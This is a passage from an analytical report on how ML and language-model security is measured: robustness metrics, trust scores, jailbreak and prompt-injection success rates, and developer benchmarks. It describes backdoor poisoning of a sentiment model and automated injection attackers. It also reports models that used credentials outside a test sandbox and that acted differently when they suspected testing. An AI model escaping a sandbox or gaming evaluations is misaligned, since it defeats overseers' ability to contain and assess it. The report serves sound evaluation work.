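robustness(A, X, M) = U(A, M(X)) / U(A, X)

If an attack cuts a model's accuracy from 90% to 45%, its robustness is 0.5. M can alter the training data, the data in use or both, so the formula covers poisoning as well as evasion. The units cancel, so robustness is a plain number in every domain.

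The paper leaves attacks that extract training data out of the formula because they do not make the predictions less useful, though it acknowledges that they can be highly damaging. A clinic's model could therefore have a robustness of 1 even if attackers could use it to identify patients.

The ratio can also favour the worse of two models, as in this invented example.

| | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack | Robustness |
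|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Model 2 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

Model 1 is more accurate both with and without an attack. Model 2 has the higher robustness score only because it had less accuracy to lose. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) makes the opposite criticism of most robustness metrics, that a model's ordinary accuracy heavily influences them. Dividing by ordinary accuracy is one way to reduce that influence. This may help a researcher study what makes models robust, but a user choosing a model needs to consider ordinary accuracy.

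The result also depends on what counts as zero utility. Suppose one fraud detector saves a bank $190,000 in a normal month and $163,000 under attack, while another saves $160,000 and $139,000. Their robustness is 0.86 and 0.87, so the second looks slightly better. If the bank subtracts the $100,000 a month it pays people to check the alarms, the savings become $90,000 and $63,000 for the first detector and $60,000 and $39,000 for the second. Robustness is now 0.70 and 0.65, so the first looks better.

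### Averaging over attacks

To compare k algorithms against m manipulations, a tester runs k × m experiments and puts the results in a table. The table shows which algorithms are vulnerable to which attacks. To name the most robust algorithm, the tester needs a single number for each one. The institute's paper suggests an average, perhaps weighted by how important or likely each manipulation is.

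| | Robustness to altered inputs | Robustness to poisoning | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Algorithm D | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

C leads if altered inputs get more than 40% of the weight, and D leads if they get less. A plain average also contains hidden weights, which depend on which attacks the tester includes. If she adds a second poisoning attack that gives the same results as the first, C's average falls to 0.50 and D's to 0.53, so D takes the lead.

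Weighting by likelihood makes sense for accidents, but attackers choose which attack to use. An attacker who knew the weaknesses of both algorithms and could poison the training data would do so against either one, leaving C with 0.3 and D with 0.5. The lowest figure in each row is therefore a better guide than the average when the attacker is well informed and can carry out every listed attack.

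### When hardening is worth its cost

The institute's paper is more useful on a narrower question, which is whether to harden an algorithm against a particular manipulation. Let A′ be the hardened version of A, and let q be the probability that an attacker manipulates a future input. The expected utility of A is:

E(A) = q · U(A, M(X)) + (1 − q) · U(A, X)

Hardening usually loses some utility when there is no attack and gains some when there is:

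cost = U(A, X) − U(A′, X)

benefit = U(A′, M(X)) − U(A, M(X))

Subtracting E(A) from E(A′) gives the expected gain:

E(A′) − E(A) = q · [U(A′, M(X)) − U(A, M(X))] + (1 − q) · [U(A′, X) − U(A, X)]

= q · benefit − (1 − q) · cost

The paper has a sign error in the middle step. It reverses the two terms in the last bracket, which would count the cost as a gain. Its conclusion is still correct, and hardening pays when:

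benefit > ((1 − q)/q) · cost

If the cost and benefit are both positive, this is the same as q > cost/(cost + benefit). For a cost of 0.02 and a benefit of 0.30, the threshold is 0.02/0.32 = 0.0625, so hardening is worthwhile if attackers manipulate more than one input in 16.

This rule is easier to transfer between domains than the ratio. Adding a constant to every utility, as the bank did when it subtracted staff costs, changes neither the cost nor the benefit. Changing the unit multiplies both by the same number, so the threshold stays the same. The values still have to come from the domain, and q is often unknown. The paper suggests repeating the calculation for a range of probabilities, but a user may need to know only whether q is above or below the threshold.

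Accuracy is a poor choice of utility when attacks are rare. Suppose q is 0.0017, the share of fraud in Zeng and colleagues' anonymised card data. If hardening lowers accuracy by 0.02 when there is no attack, it would have to raise accuracy under attack by more than 11.7, but accuracy cannot rise by more than 1. The rule would therefore reject any such defence, however well it worked. A bank would need a utility function that counts a missed fraud as much worse than a false alarm.

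### What robustness costs in accuracy

*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library for testing how a defence affects both the risk it targets and other risks. One experiment used adversarial training on four data sets. The table gives the results for an attack budget of 0.03, and its last column applies the hardening rule to them, with accuracy as the utility.

| Data set | Ordinary accuracy, before and after hardening | Accuracy under attack, before and after hardening | Hardening pays if q is above |
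|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 83.3%, 70.7% | 9.1%, 38.9% | 30% |
| Photographs of faces | 82.9%, 77.8% | 18.0%, 55.1% | 12% |
| Pictures of clothing | 85.7%, 84.9% | 42.5%, 74.6% | 2% |
| Census records | 82.0%, 82.9% | 42.4%, 80.3% | 0% |

The small gain on census records is within the normal variation between runs, so hardening caused little or no loss in performance there. On CIFAR-10 the loss was large, and its size depended on the budget. The threshold for q was about 5% at a budget of 0.01 and 47% at 0.05. A single figure for the performance lost to hardening would therefore be misleading, even for one algorithm on one data set.

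There is a theoretical argument that some conflict is unavoidable. Suppose a task offers one strong clue, which is right 90% of the time and which an attacker can't alter, and hundreds of faint clues. Together the faint clues are right 99% of the time, but an attacker can reverse them all with small changes. A model that uses the faint clues has 99% accuracy without an attack and about 1% under attack. A model that uses the strong clue has 90% accuracy in both cases. No model can have 99% accuracy without an attack and 90% under attack, because the clues disagree in the same way whether the strong clue is wrong or an attacker has reversed the faint ones. Under the hardening rule, the strong clue is the better choice if q is above about 9%.

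The argument holds only if an attacker can make an example of one class look like an example of another without exceeding the budget, which isn't possible in many real tasks. If examples of different classes always differ by more than twice the budget, a perfect classifier could give every altered input the label of its original and make no errors, with or without an attack. A photograph of a cat and one of a lorry, for example, differ by far more than a few levels of brightness. The accuracy that image models lose may therefore come from imperfect training methods or too little data, in which case better methods could recover it.

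The reply seems right about what is possible in principle, and the census results show that robust models don't always lose accuracy. But people have to choose among existing models, and on harder image tasks the robust ones are still clearly less accurate.

### Defences that change other risks

A combined score must also account for defences that affect more than one risk. Waheed and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter language model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. They planted a backdoor by adding a rare letter sequence to some of the 67,349 training sentences and giving those sentences their chosen label. The table shows how often the backdoor worked without a defence, with differential privacy at ε = 1, and with ONION, a filter that removes out-of-place words.

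| Poisoned sentences | No defence | Differential privacy | Word filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 50.2% | 8.1% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 98.6% | 8.3% |

Differential privacy is a defence against leaks, but it also almost eliminated the backdoor when there were few poisoned sentences. It limits the influence of any single record, so it protects less as the number of poisoned records grows. It would have been rated excellent at stopping backdoors in a test with only 67 poisoned sentences, but useless in a test with only 3,367. It also lowered accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points, compared with about 2 for the filter.

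The evidence on model stealing is less clear. As Waheed and colleagues increased the strength of adversarial training, copies of the trained models generally agreed with the originals more often. On the face photographs, agreement rose from 88% to almost 100%, while the adversarially trained model's accuracy fell to 66%. The researchers suggest that adversarial training may make models easier to steal.

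That conclusion seems premature, because the experiment did not include copies of undefended models. In a separate experiment in the same paper, copies of undefended models agreed with the originals 99.1% of the time on census records and 86.5% on CIFAR-10. Nearly all the figures for hardened models on the same data were the same or lower. A model that gives most photographs the same label is also easy to copy, which may explain the result for faces.

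Saving money on training can affect security too. In *No Free Efficiency*, Liu, Sakuma and colleagues (2026) compared image models trained from scratch with models that started from a public pre-trained network and needed less new data. They adjusted the amount of training data until each pair had nearly the same accuracy. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results.

| | Trained from scratch | Started from a public network |
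|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| Average number of attack steps that failed to fool the model | 3.58 | 1.00 |
| Training records identified at a 0.1% false positive rate | 0.05% | 0.21% |
| Agreement with a copy, if the thief starts from scratch | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Agreement with a copy, if the thief starts from the same public network | 75.8% | 78.5% |

Liu and colleagues found that models that needed less compute were easier to fool and leaked more about their training data in all four combinations of data set and network design they tried. The difference in resistance to evasion is large, but the leakage result is weaker, because random guessing would identify 0.1% of training records and the attacks were simpler than the likelihood ratio attack.

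The last two rows matter most for a combined score. The cheaper model is harder to steal if the attacker starts from scratch but easier to steal if the attacker starts from the same public network, so the security ranking depends on the threat model. A score that included "resistance to theft" would have to assume one kind of attacker. An attacker who starts from the public network is the more realistic assumption when anyone can download it.

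### Trust scores

Many proposals combine measurements into one score with a weighted average. *A Framework Quantifying Trustworthiness of Supervised Machine and Deep Learning Models* (Huertas Celdran, Kreischer and colleagues, 2023) converts each measurement into a mark from 1 to 5. It averages the marks within each of four categories, then averages the category scores. Users can change the conversions and the weights, but the categories count equally by default. The paper demonstrates the method on two support vector machines that detect attacks on small internet-connected devices.

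| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Explainability | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Robustness | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Accountability | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Overall trust score | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Accuracy (not part of the average) | 0.85 | 0.87 |

About half of the difference in the overall score comes from accountability, which includes how the developers prepared the data and whether they filled in a fact sheet. A developer could raise the score by filling in the fact sheet, without making the model harder to attack.

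The average also adds little here. The first model does at least as well in every category, so it wins under any weights. The second model's only advantage is 2 percentage points of accuracy, which could easily be chance, since one model was tested on 888 examples and the other on 391.

Another problem is that the robustness mark is least reliable for comparing different types of algorithm. Huertas Celdran and colleagues use one set of tests for neural networks, another for decision trees and a third for support vector machines, so a mark of 3.5 doesn't mean the same thing for a random forest as for a neural network.

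Weighting every measure equally can still favour one kind of measure over another. *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification* (2026) ranks models that classify cervical cells. It uses the equally weighted average of eight measures, to avoid favouring accuracy over reliability. But only three of the eight measure how well the model classifies, while five measure reliability or loss, so those five get 62.5% of the weight.

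Any average also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, so a helpful but insecure AI agent could get a high mark. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for testing agents, limits this with a cap. It takes a weighted sum of ten scores out of 100, but the total can't exceed 30 if the agent scores 29.9 or less on security or on either of two other critical components.

However, the cap can turn a tiny difference in the security score into a large difference in the total. Suppose security has 15% of the weight and an agent scores 90 on everything else. With a security score of 30, its total is 81. With 29.9, the cap reduces its total to 30. Few tests are precise enough to justify a 51-point drop for a difference of 0.1. The framework's designers also say they have not yet calibrated the weights.

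### Measures with a shared formula

SAFE metrics take a different approach. They use one formula for accuracy, robustness and explainability, so the results start out on the same scale. Chen, Giudici and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE Quantum Machine Learning with Variational Quantum Classifiers*, define the general form as:

RG(Y, Y′) = 1 − D(Y, Y′)/G(Y)

Y and Y′ are two sets of values, D is the distance between their distributions, and G measures how spread out Y is. For accuracy, Y is the true answers and Y′ the predictions. For robustness, Y and Y′ are the predictions before and after someone alters the data, and for explainability, before and after someone removes part of the input. Chen and colleagues argue that this shared form allows an overall score. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) extends this family of measures to fairness.

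The shared form puts the measures in the same units, but the formula doesn't determine how much of one is worth giving up for another. A 0.05 drop in accuracy could mean missed tumours, while the same drop in explainability means only that predictions change more when part of a scan is missing. The robustness measure compares a model with itself, so a model that is consistently wrong can still score well.

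It isn't clear that a higher explainability score is better. In their experiment on brain scans, Chen and colleagues blurred the regions that seemed most relevant and gave higher scores to models whose predictions changed less. But if the blurred region contains the tumour, a model that still predicts the tumour type with high confidence may be relying on irrelevant features.

Each measure also depends on settings such as the amount of noise. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) calculates the area under a curve that covers all the settings instead of choosing one. Like the area under a security curve, this gives settings that a user may never encounter the same weight as the others.

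### Risk scores

FRAME's risk scores multiply likelihood by harm, but they are not expected losses, which would require a true probability and an amount of money. The likelihood is not a true probability because Shapira and colleagues rescale one part of it, feasibility, by taking logarithms and stretching the results to run from 0 for the least feasible attack to 1 for the most feasible.

Suppose three attacks have feasibility scores of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, which rescaling changes to 1, 0.5 and 0. If the first would do harm of 0.2 and the second 0.5, and all the attacks have the same success rate, the original scores give the first attack a higher risk than the second (0.20 versus 0.05). The rescaled scores give the second a higher risk than the first (0.25 versus 0.20). The third gets a risk of zero however much harm it would do. FRAME can therefore rank attacks in the wrong order even within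 one system, if the owner meant the answers as probabilities.

Shapira and colleagues also show how to update the scores after an owner adds a defence. They multiply an attack's risk score by its success rate against models with that defence, so a score of 6.0 and a success rate of 30% give 1.8. But the original score already includes the success rate without the defence. If that rate was 50% and the attack has only a digital version, the new score should be 6.0 × 0.3/0.5 = 3.6. Their method would halve this attack's score even if the defence had no effect.

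The update also leaves the scores for other types of attack unchanged. In the example of a system that scores product reviews, adversarial training lowers the two evasion risks from 5.984 and 5.593 to 1.795 and 1.678, but the risks of theft and delay stay the same. Because side effects varied so much in the experiments with *AMULET*, an owner should measure the other risks again after adding a defence.

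*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) keeps more of its scores separate. It rates how well an organisation has put its protections in place, with one score for preventing incidents and another for responding to them in each of three areas: confidentiality, integrity and availability. An organisation can also set minimum levels, so that good backups can't offset poor protection of private data. The scores still depend on weights that people assign by judgement, and they reflect protections on paper more than the results of attacks.

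### Keeping the measurements separate

A user can also list the measurements side by side and remove only the options that another option dominates. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. In the first example, Model 1 dominates Model 2, so a user can discard Model 2 without deciding how much robustness matters.

Suppose there is also a Model 3, with an accuracy of 0.85 without an attack and 0.70 under attack. Model 1 is more accurate by 0.10 without an attack, and Model 3 is more accurate by 0.13 under attack. If q is the share of inputs that attackers manipulate, the two models have equal expected accuracy when 0.10 · (1 − q) = 0.13 · q, which gives q = 0.43. The user should choose Model 3 if she expects attackers to manipulate more than 43% of inputs and Model 1 if she expects fewer. With separate scores, she can make this choice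 using her own estimate of q, which she is better placed to judge than the designer of a general score.

The brain-scan results show how this works with real data. All five models used the same features from 6,056 scans. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Accuracy as test scans are removed | Stability under noise | Stability under rotation and shifting | Stability under blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
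| Support vector machine | 0.949 | 0.939 | 0.939 | 0.709 |
| Hybrid with a simulated quantum circuit | 0.947 | 0.941 | 0.916 | 0.688 |
| Random forest | 0.940 | 0.889 | 0.924 | 0.713 |
| Small neural network | 0.928 | 0.936 | 0.925 | 0.700 |
| Logistic regression | 0.929 | 0.833 | 0.894 | 0.648 |

The support vector machine beats or ties the neural network and logistic regression on every measure. The hybrid model beats it only under noise, by 0.002, and the random forest beats it only under blurring, by 0.004. Both gaps are smaller than the variation between repeated tests. The support vector machine is therefore a reasonable choice on these measures, and choosing it doesn't require weighting them. The hybrid model's lead under noise is also a weak reason to call it the most robust, since it came fourth out of five when Chen and colleagues rotated and shifted the scans.

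The support vector machine and the random forest have no result for one further attack, which needs gradients, but Chen and colleagues give both models a zero for it in a summary chart. Averaging the chart's values would penalise the two models for a test that nobody ran. A list of separate results could show a blank instead of a zero, which readers would easily understand.

This approach becomes less useful as the number of measures grows. If each of ten independent measures is equally likely to favour either of two models, the chance that a particular model wins on all ten is 1 in 1,024. With that many measures, almost no option is ruled out, and the user still has to decide which measures matter. A long list can also let researchers avoid that decision. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) criticises papers that present their own model as the best compromise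 without stating what balance between the measures they consider best.

### When one score is justified

A single score makes sense when the user can express every consequence in the same unit and estimate how often each occurs. A bank with good records of fraud losses and the cost of false alarms can nearly do this, so expected profit is a better basis for its choice than a list of separate scores. A hospital would find it harder because it would have to put a price on a missed tumour and a leaked diagnosis. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) argues that reducing harm with several dimensions to a single number loses information.

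A combined score is also fairly safe to use if the same option ranks first under every set of weights that the people affected would defend. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) reports its combined score with 25%, 50% and 75% of the weight on task performance, which makes this easier to check. If the top option changes with the weights, as it does between algorithms C and D, the choice depends on the reader's priorities. An organisation might also use a rough score to decide which of its 200 models to test first, since a mistake would only delay a test.

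A combined score would be much harder to defend as a pass mark for every domain. If a regulator required 3 out of 5 on the four-part trust score, a model with the lowest possible robustness mark could pass by averaging 3.7 on the other three parts. Separate minimums for each part would prevent that, and the regulator could set them differently for hospitals and banks.

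## Can general-purpose language models be compared on security?

A company may use a general-purpose language model to answer customers, write software and read contracts. Buyers in very different domains choose among the same few models, so a general measure of security would be especially useful for these models.

Security is also harder to define, because the harm from a failure depends on what the model can access. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless to an isolated chatbot and dangerous to a model that can change a database. Developers call a model that uses tools to take such actions an agent.

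Suppose two companies use the same model to process invoices. Each company receives 100 malicious invoices a year, and each malicious invoice has a 1% chance of taking control of the agent, so both companies should expect about one such failure a year. The failure may cost the first company nothing if its agent can only draft replies for an employee to check, but it may cost the second company $10,000 if its agent can pay bills of up to that amount without approval.

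Most security tests of general-purpose language models cover jailbreaks and prompt injections, which membership inference does not measure. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to break its developer's safety rules. In a prompt injection, the model treats text from an attacker as an instruction. The injection is indirect if the text is in something the model reads while working on a task, such as an email or a web page.

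### What an attack success rate counts

Testers usually report an attack success rate for both kinds of failure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that this name covers several different quantities. Many studies of language models report the share of goals that an attacker reaches at least once, rather than the share of attempts that succeed. A goal might be obtaining one particular piece of forbidden advice.

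The rate therefore depends on which goals the testers choose. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods using 160 requests that were supposed to violate developers' policies. Some were innocuous, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests about politics, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that gives helpful answers to the acceptable requests gets a worse security score.

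The number of attempts matters even more. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Tries | Chance of at least one success if p = 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 392 | 98.1% |

The last row reflects a real comparison. The paper that introduced a jailbreak method called Generation Exploitation reported a success rate of 89%, against 31% for a rival method. It scored its own method on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, but scored the rival on only one response. Chouldechova and colleagues also put Chu's 160 requests to an older model, Llama 2, without a jailbreak method. They sampled 50 responses to each request, with settings that made the responses vary widely, and the model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on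 that model, with a different judge.

The formula assumes that every goal is equally hard to reach. If one goal in 100 succeeds every time and the other 99 never do, the average for a single try is also 1%, but it stays at 1% after 100 tries. Real results fall between these extremes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a document describing the model's safety tests, includes a coding test with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Attempts against an older model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded 2.68% of the time. If the scenarios had been equally hard, at least one attempt should have succeeded in nearly all of them, but 13 had no successes. Nobody can reliably convert a rate for one try into a rate for many without knowing how much the scenarios differ in difficulty.

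Someone also has to decide whether each attack succeeded, and testers often give this job to another language model. If α is the true success rate, the judge reports on average:

measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two models. The judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model's responses, and a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the second's. It classifies 80% of the attacks on each model correctly, but it reports a success rate of 46% for the first model and 60% for the second.

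Testers can correct the error by having people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each model to estimate the judge's TPR and FPR on that model. They then subtract the FPR from the measured rate and divide by TPR − FPR. In the example, this gives 0.30/0.60 = 50% for both models. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies rarely report the judge's accuracy for each model.

Finally, testers can report the attack success rate as a share of attempts or as a share of scenarios. In Anthropic's test of Fable 5.1 operating a computer, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, in two different scenarios out of 14. The attack success rate is therefore 0.07% of attempts or 14% of scenarios.

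### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues borrow two conditions from measurement theory in the social sciences. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the quantities behind the two rates be worth comparing. Comparing a two-year survival rate for one drug with a three-year rate for another can't show which drug is better, however many patients take part. The second, measurement validity, requires that each test measure its quantity accurately. To meet both conditions, testers need to state what counts as success, what range of goals the test represents, and what resources the attacker has.

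These conditions are enough for a fair comparison, but a comparison that fails them can still be informative if its flaw biases the result against the conclusion. If one model fails on 30% of goals after one try and another fails on 20% of the same goals after 50 tries of the same attack, the second is more secure on that test, because giving the first model's attacker more tries could only widen the gap.

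Comparisons across published studies are much weaker. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, examined 40 benchmarks and concluded that comparing their results is nearly impossible without rerunning the tests. Twelve use attack success rate or a close variant as their main measure, while the others use measures such as harm scores and rates of unsafe behaviour. Only two weight failures by severity, so most would count an unnecessary notification the same as a $10,000 transfer to the wrong account.

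Even one tester's results can depend on the form of the test. The technology company Cisco tested 15 models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker could respond to refusals. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these success rates:

| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
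| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 swap ranks, and Nova Micro moves from last to third of these five. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut its rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%, so a model's name alone doesn't fully identify what Cisco tested.

### Measuring usefulness and security together

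An agent that refuses every task is very hard to hijack, and so is one too incompetent to carry out the attacker's instructions. Good tests of agents therefore measure usefulness as well. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, uses three measures:

- clean utility, the share of users' tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack
- utility under attack, the share of attack cases in which it still completes the user's task
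- attack success rate, the share of attack cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved

An agent under attack may complete the user's task and also obey the attacker. If it completes 80 of 100 tasks and the attacker succeeds in 10 cases, it could have completed anywhere from 70 to 80 tasks safely. Measuring both outcomes together removes this uncertainty. ST-WebAgentBench, for example, counts a task as complete only if the agent also follows the stated policies. According to Li and colleagues, agents' scores on this benchmark's measure are on average less than two-thirds of their ordinary completion rates. But 24 of the 40 benchmarks they examined measure only safety.

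AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, measures both. It has 97 user tasks in settings such as banking, travel and office work, and 629 security cases that combine a user's task with an attacker's goal. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that in benchmarks of this kind, a program checks the final state of the simulated environment, such as whether money has moved. This avoids the errors of a judge model.

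Li and colleagues ran AgentDojo, a test of indirect prompt injection, on 12 models from early 2026, but their results look wrong. They report that attacks succeeded in 100% of cases against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but in only 40% against Grok 4.20. Yet none of the first three models failed in 50 cases from InjecAgent, which also tests indirect prompt injection. The researchers suggest that very capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones, but such agents should have failed InjecAgent too. It seems more likely that the AgentDojo column shows the share of attacks that failed. Their main experimental finding, that four benchmarks rank models no more consistently than chance would, relies partly on this column.

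Anthropic published a simpler joint test in September 2026. The company gave its coding agent 61 malicious requests, which the agent should refuse, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, which it should carry out. Each model received every request ten times. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, but Mythos has fewer safeguards.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests completed |
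|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |

Mythos 5 does at least as well as Mythos 5.1 and Sonnet 5 in both columns, though its lead over Mythos 5.1 is only a few responses out of 610. Opus 5 completes slightly more permitted requests than Mythos 5 but refuses noticeably fewer malicious ones, so the choice between them depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. The test covers malicious users and doesn't measure whether an outsider can hijack the agent.

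### Are the developers' figures comparable?

Developers have begun to report results from a shared benchmark for hijacking. The security company Gray Swan built it from attacks that people submitted in public competitions, keeping those that worked against several models. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that one such competition drew 464 participants and more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Gray Swan runs the benchmark itself.

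Both Anthropic and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) published results in the first days of September.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the benchmark | 1,804 | 1,810 |
| Kinds of task | Coding, tool use, operating a computer | Coding, tool use, operating a computer |
| Protections during the test | General blocking software, but no special protection against injections | A version with safeguards enabled |
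| Attack success rate over 15 tries | 1.0% | 8.5% |

These two figures are reasonably comparable. The tester, the number of tries and almost all the attacks appear to be the same. The safeguards differ, but Anthropic left out its special protection against injections, which should have made Fable 5.1 look worse. Fable 5.1's 1.0% rate comes from only five successful attacks in about 7,100 runs, but even twice as many successes would have put the rate near 2%. The results are good evidence that Fable 5.1 resisted this set of attacks better than Astra did. They are weaker evidence about new attacks, because the set is fixed and both developers helped design the competition behind it, so they may have trained their models on similar examples.

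The date of a result also matters, because benchmarks change. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported July results from an earlier version of the benchmark, with attack success rates over 15 tries of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. Gray Swan then added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the September rates were 4.8% and 6.5%. Both rates more than doubled, though Opus 5's remained lower. Comparing Opus 5's July rate with Astra's September rate would therefore greatly exaggerate the difference between the two models.

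OpenAI's internal test of indirect injections shows a larger improvement than Gray Swan's benchmark does. In the internal test, which averages over single queries, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so failures fell to about an eighteenth of their previous level. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate over 15 tries was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, about a threefold improvement. The different ways of averaging explain little of this gap, since converting the Gray Swan figures to single tries, assuming independent attempts, gives an improvement of about 3.5 times. A likelier reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against the same kind of automated attacker that it uses in the internal test.

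Anthropic also tested four of its models, all with reasoning turned on, against automated attackers that learn from experience. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded. "Probes" are software that checks incoming data for planted instructions, and "auto mode" adds a second program that blocks dangerous actions. The browser test used attacks that testers had developed against an earlier Claude model.

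| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 9.26% | 9.70% | 2.68% | 0.30% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 86.87% | 90.93% | 19.47% |
| Coding, stronger attacker, with probes | 12.80% | 34.09% | 18.21% | 15.76% |
| Operating a computer | 0.07% | 2.50% | 0.18% | 2.25% |
| Browsing | 2.64% | 6.04% | 2.09% | 0.28% |
| Browsing, with auto mode | 0% | 0.09% | 0% | 0% |

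Opus 5 drops from second place to last when the coding attacker improves, and Fable 5.1 takes first place from Sonnet 5 when Anthropic switches on the probes, so a buyer can't tell from any one row which model is the most secure. The absolute rates are also higher than most real attackers could expect, because the coding attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. It trained by attacking earlier Claude models, so using it to compare Claude with a competitor's model would probably make the competitor's model look more secure than it is.

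Some figures listed under one model mainly describe another. When Anthropic's software detects a possible cybersecurity request to Fable 5.1, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. No attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest, because the software may have diverted the most effective attacks.

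### Shared tests or tests of the deployed system?

The best case for shared tests is that some differences between models are too large for details of method to explain. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, tested four models under the same conditions in July 2026. It ran 1,500 combinations of publicly documented jailbreak techniques against each, on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives the results:

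| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Cost is a useful unit because it means much the same in every area tested. A company worried about this kind of misuse has good reason to avoid the first two models or add its own safeguards. But the test can't separate the other two, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it doesn't measure other kinds of security. On Gray Swan's September benchmark, the rates for those two models were 6.5% and 27.0%, respectively.

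The case for testing only the deployed system is that a model's score omits most of what determines the harm. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, for example, argue that privacy should be treated as a property of the whole application, because a model prevented from memorising its training data can still retrieve documents that a user has no right to see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, recommends publishing security results with task performance, the versions of the model and surrounding software, the agent's permissions and the computing budget. Fixed sets of attacks also go out of date, as Nasr and colleagues showed when they defeated 12 published defences.

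A company can use a shared test to narrow its choice of model before it has built anything. It then needs its own test to decide whether its agent may send emails or pay bills without approval, and it should repeat that test whenever the model, tools or permissions change.

A perfect result in such a test still leaves some risk. In the browser test, auto mode stopped all 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1. If the attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, the attackers' true success rate could be almost 0.3%. An agent that faced 1,000 such attacks a year might fail up to three times.

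Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weak isolated environment. Mythos 5.2, released in November, used files or credentials from outside the environment in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Compared with earlier Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement could therefore disappear outside the test. A company can check by searching records of the agent's everyday work for similar use of outside files or credentials.

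## What do standards and laws require to be measured?

Customers and regulators can rarely run such tests themselves, so they rely on standards that specify what developers should test and record. Whoever writes a standard has to decide which requirements can be the same for every product and which must depend on the product's use. Computer security specialists faced that decision long before machine learning became common.

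### Common Criteria

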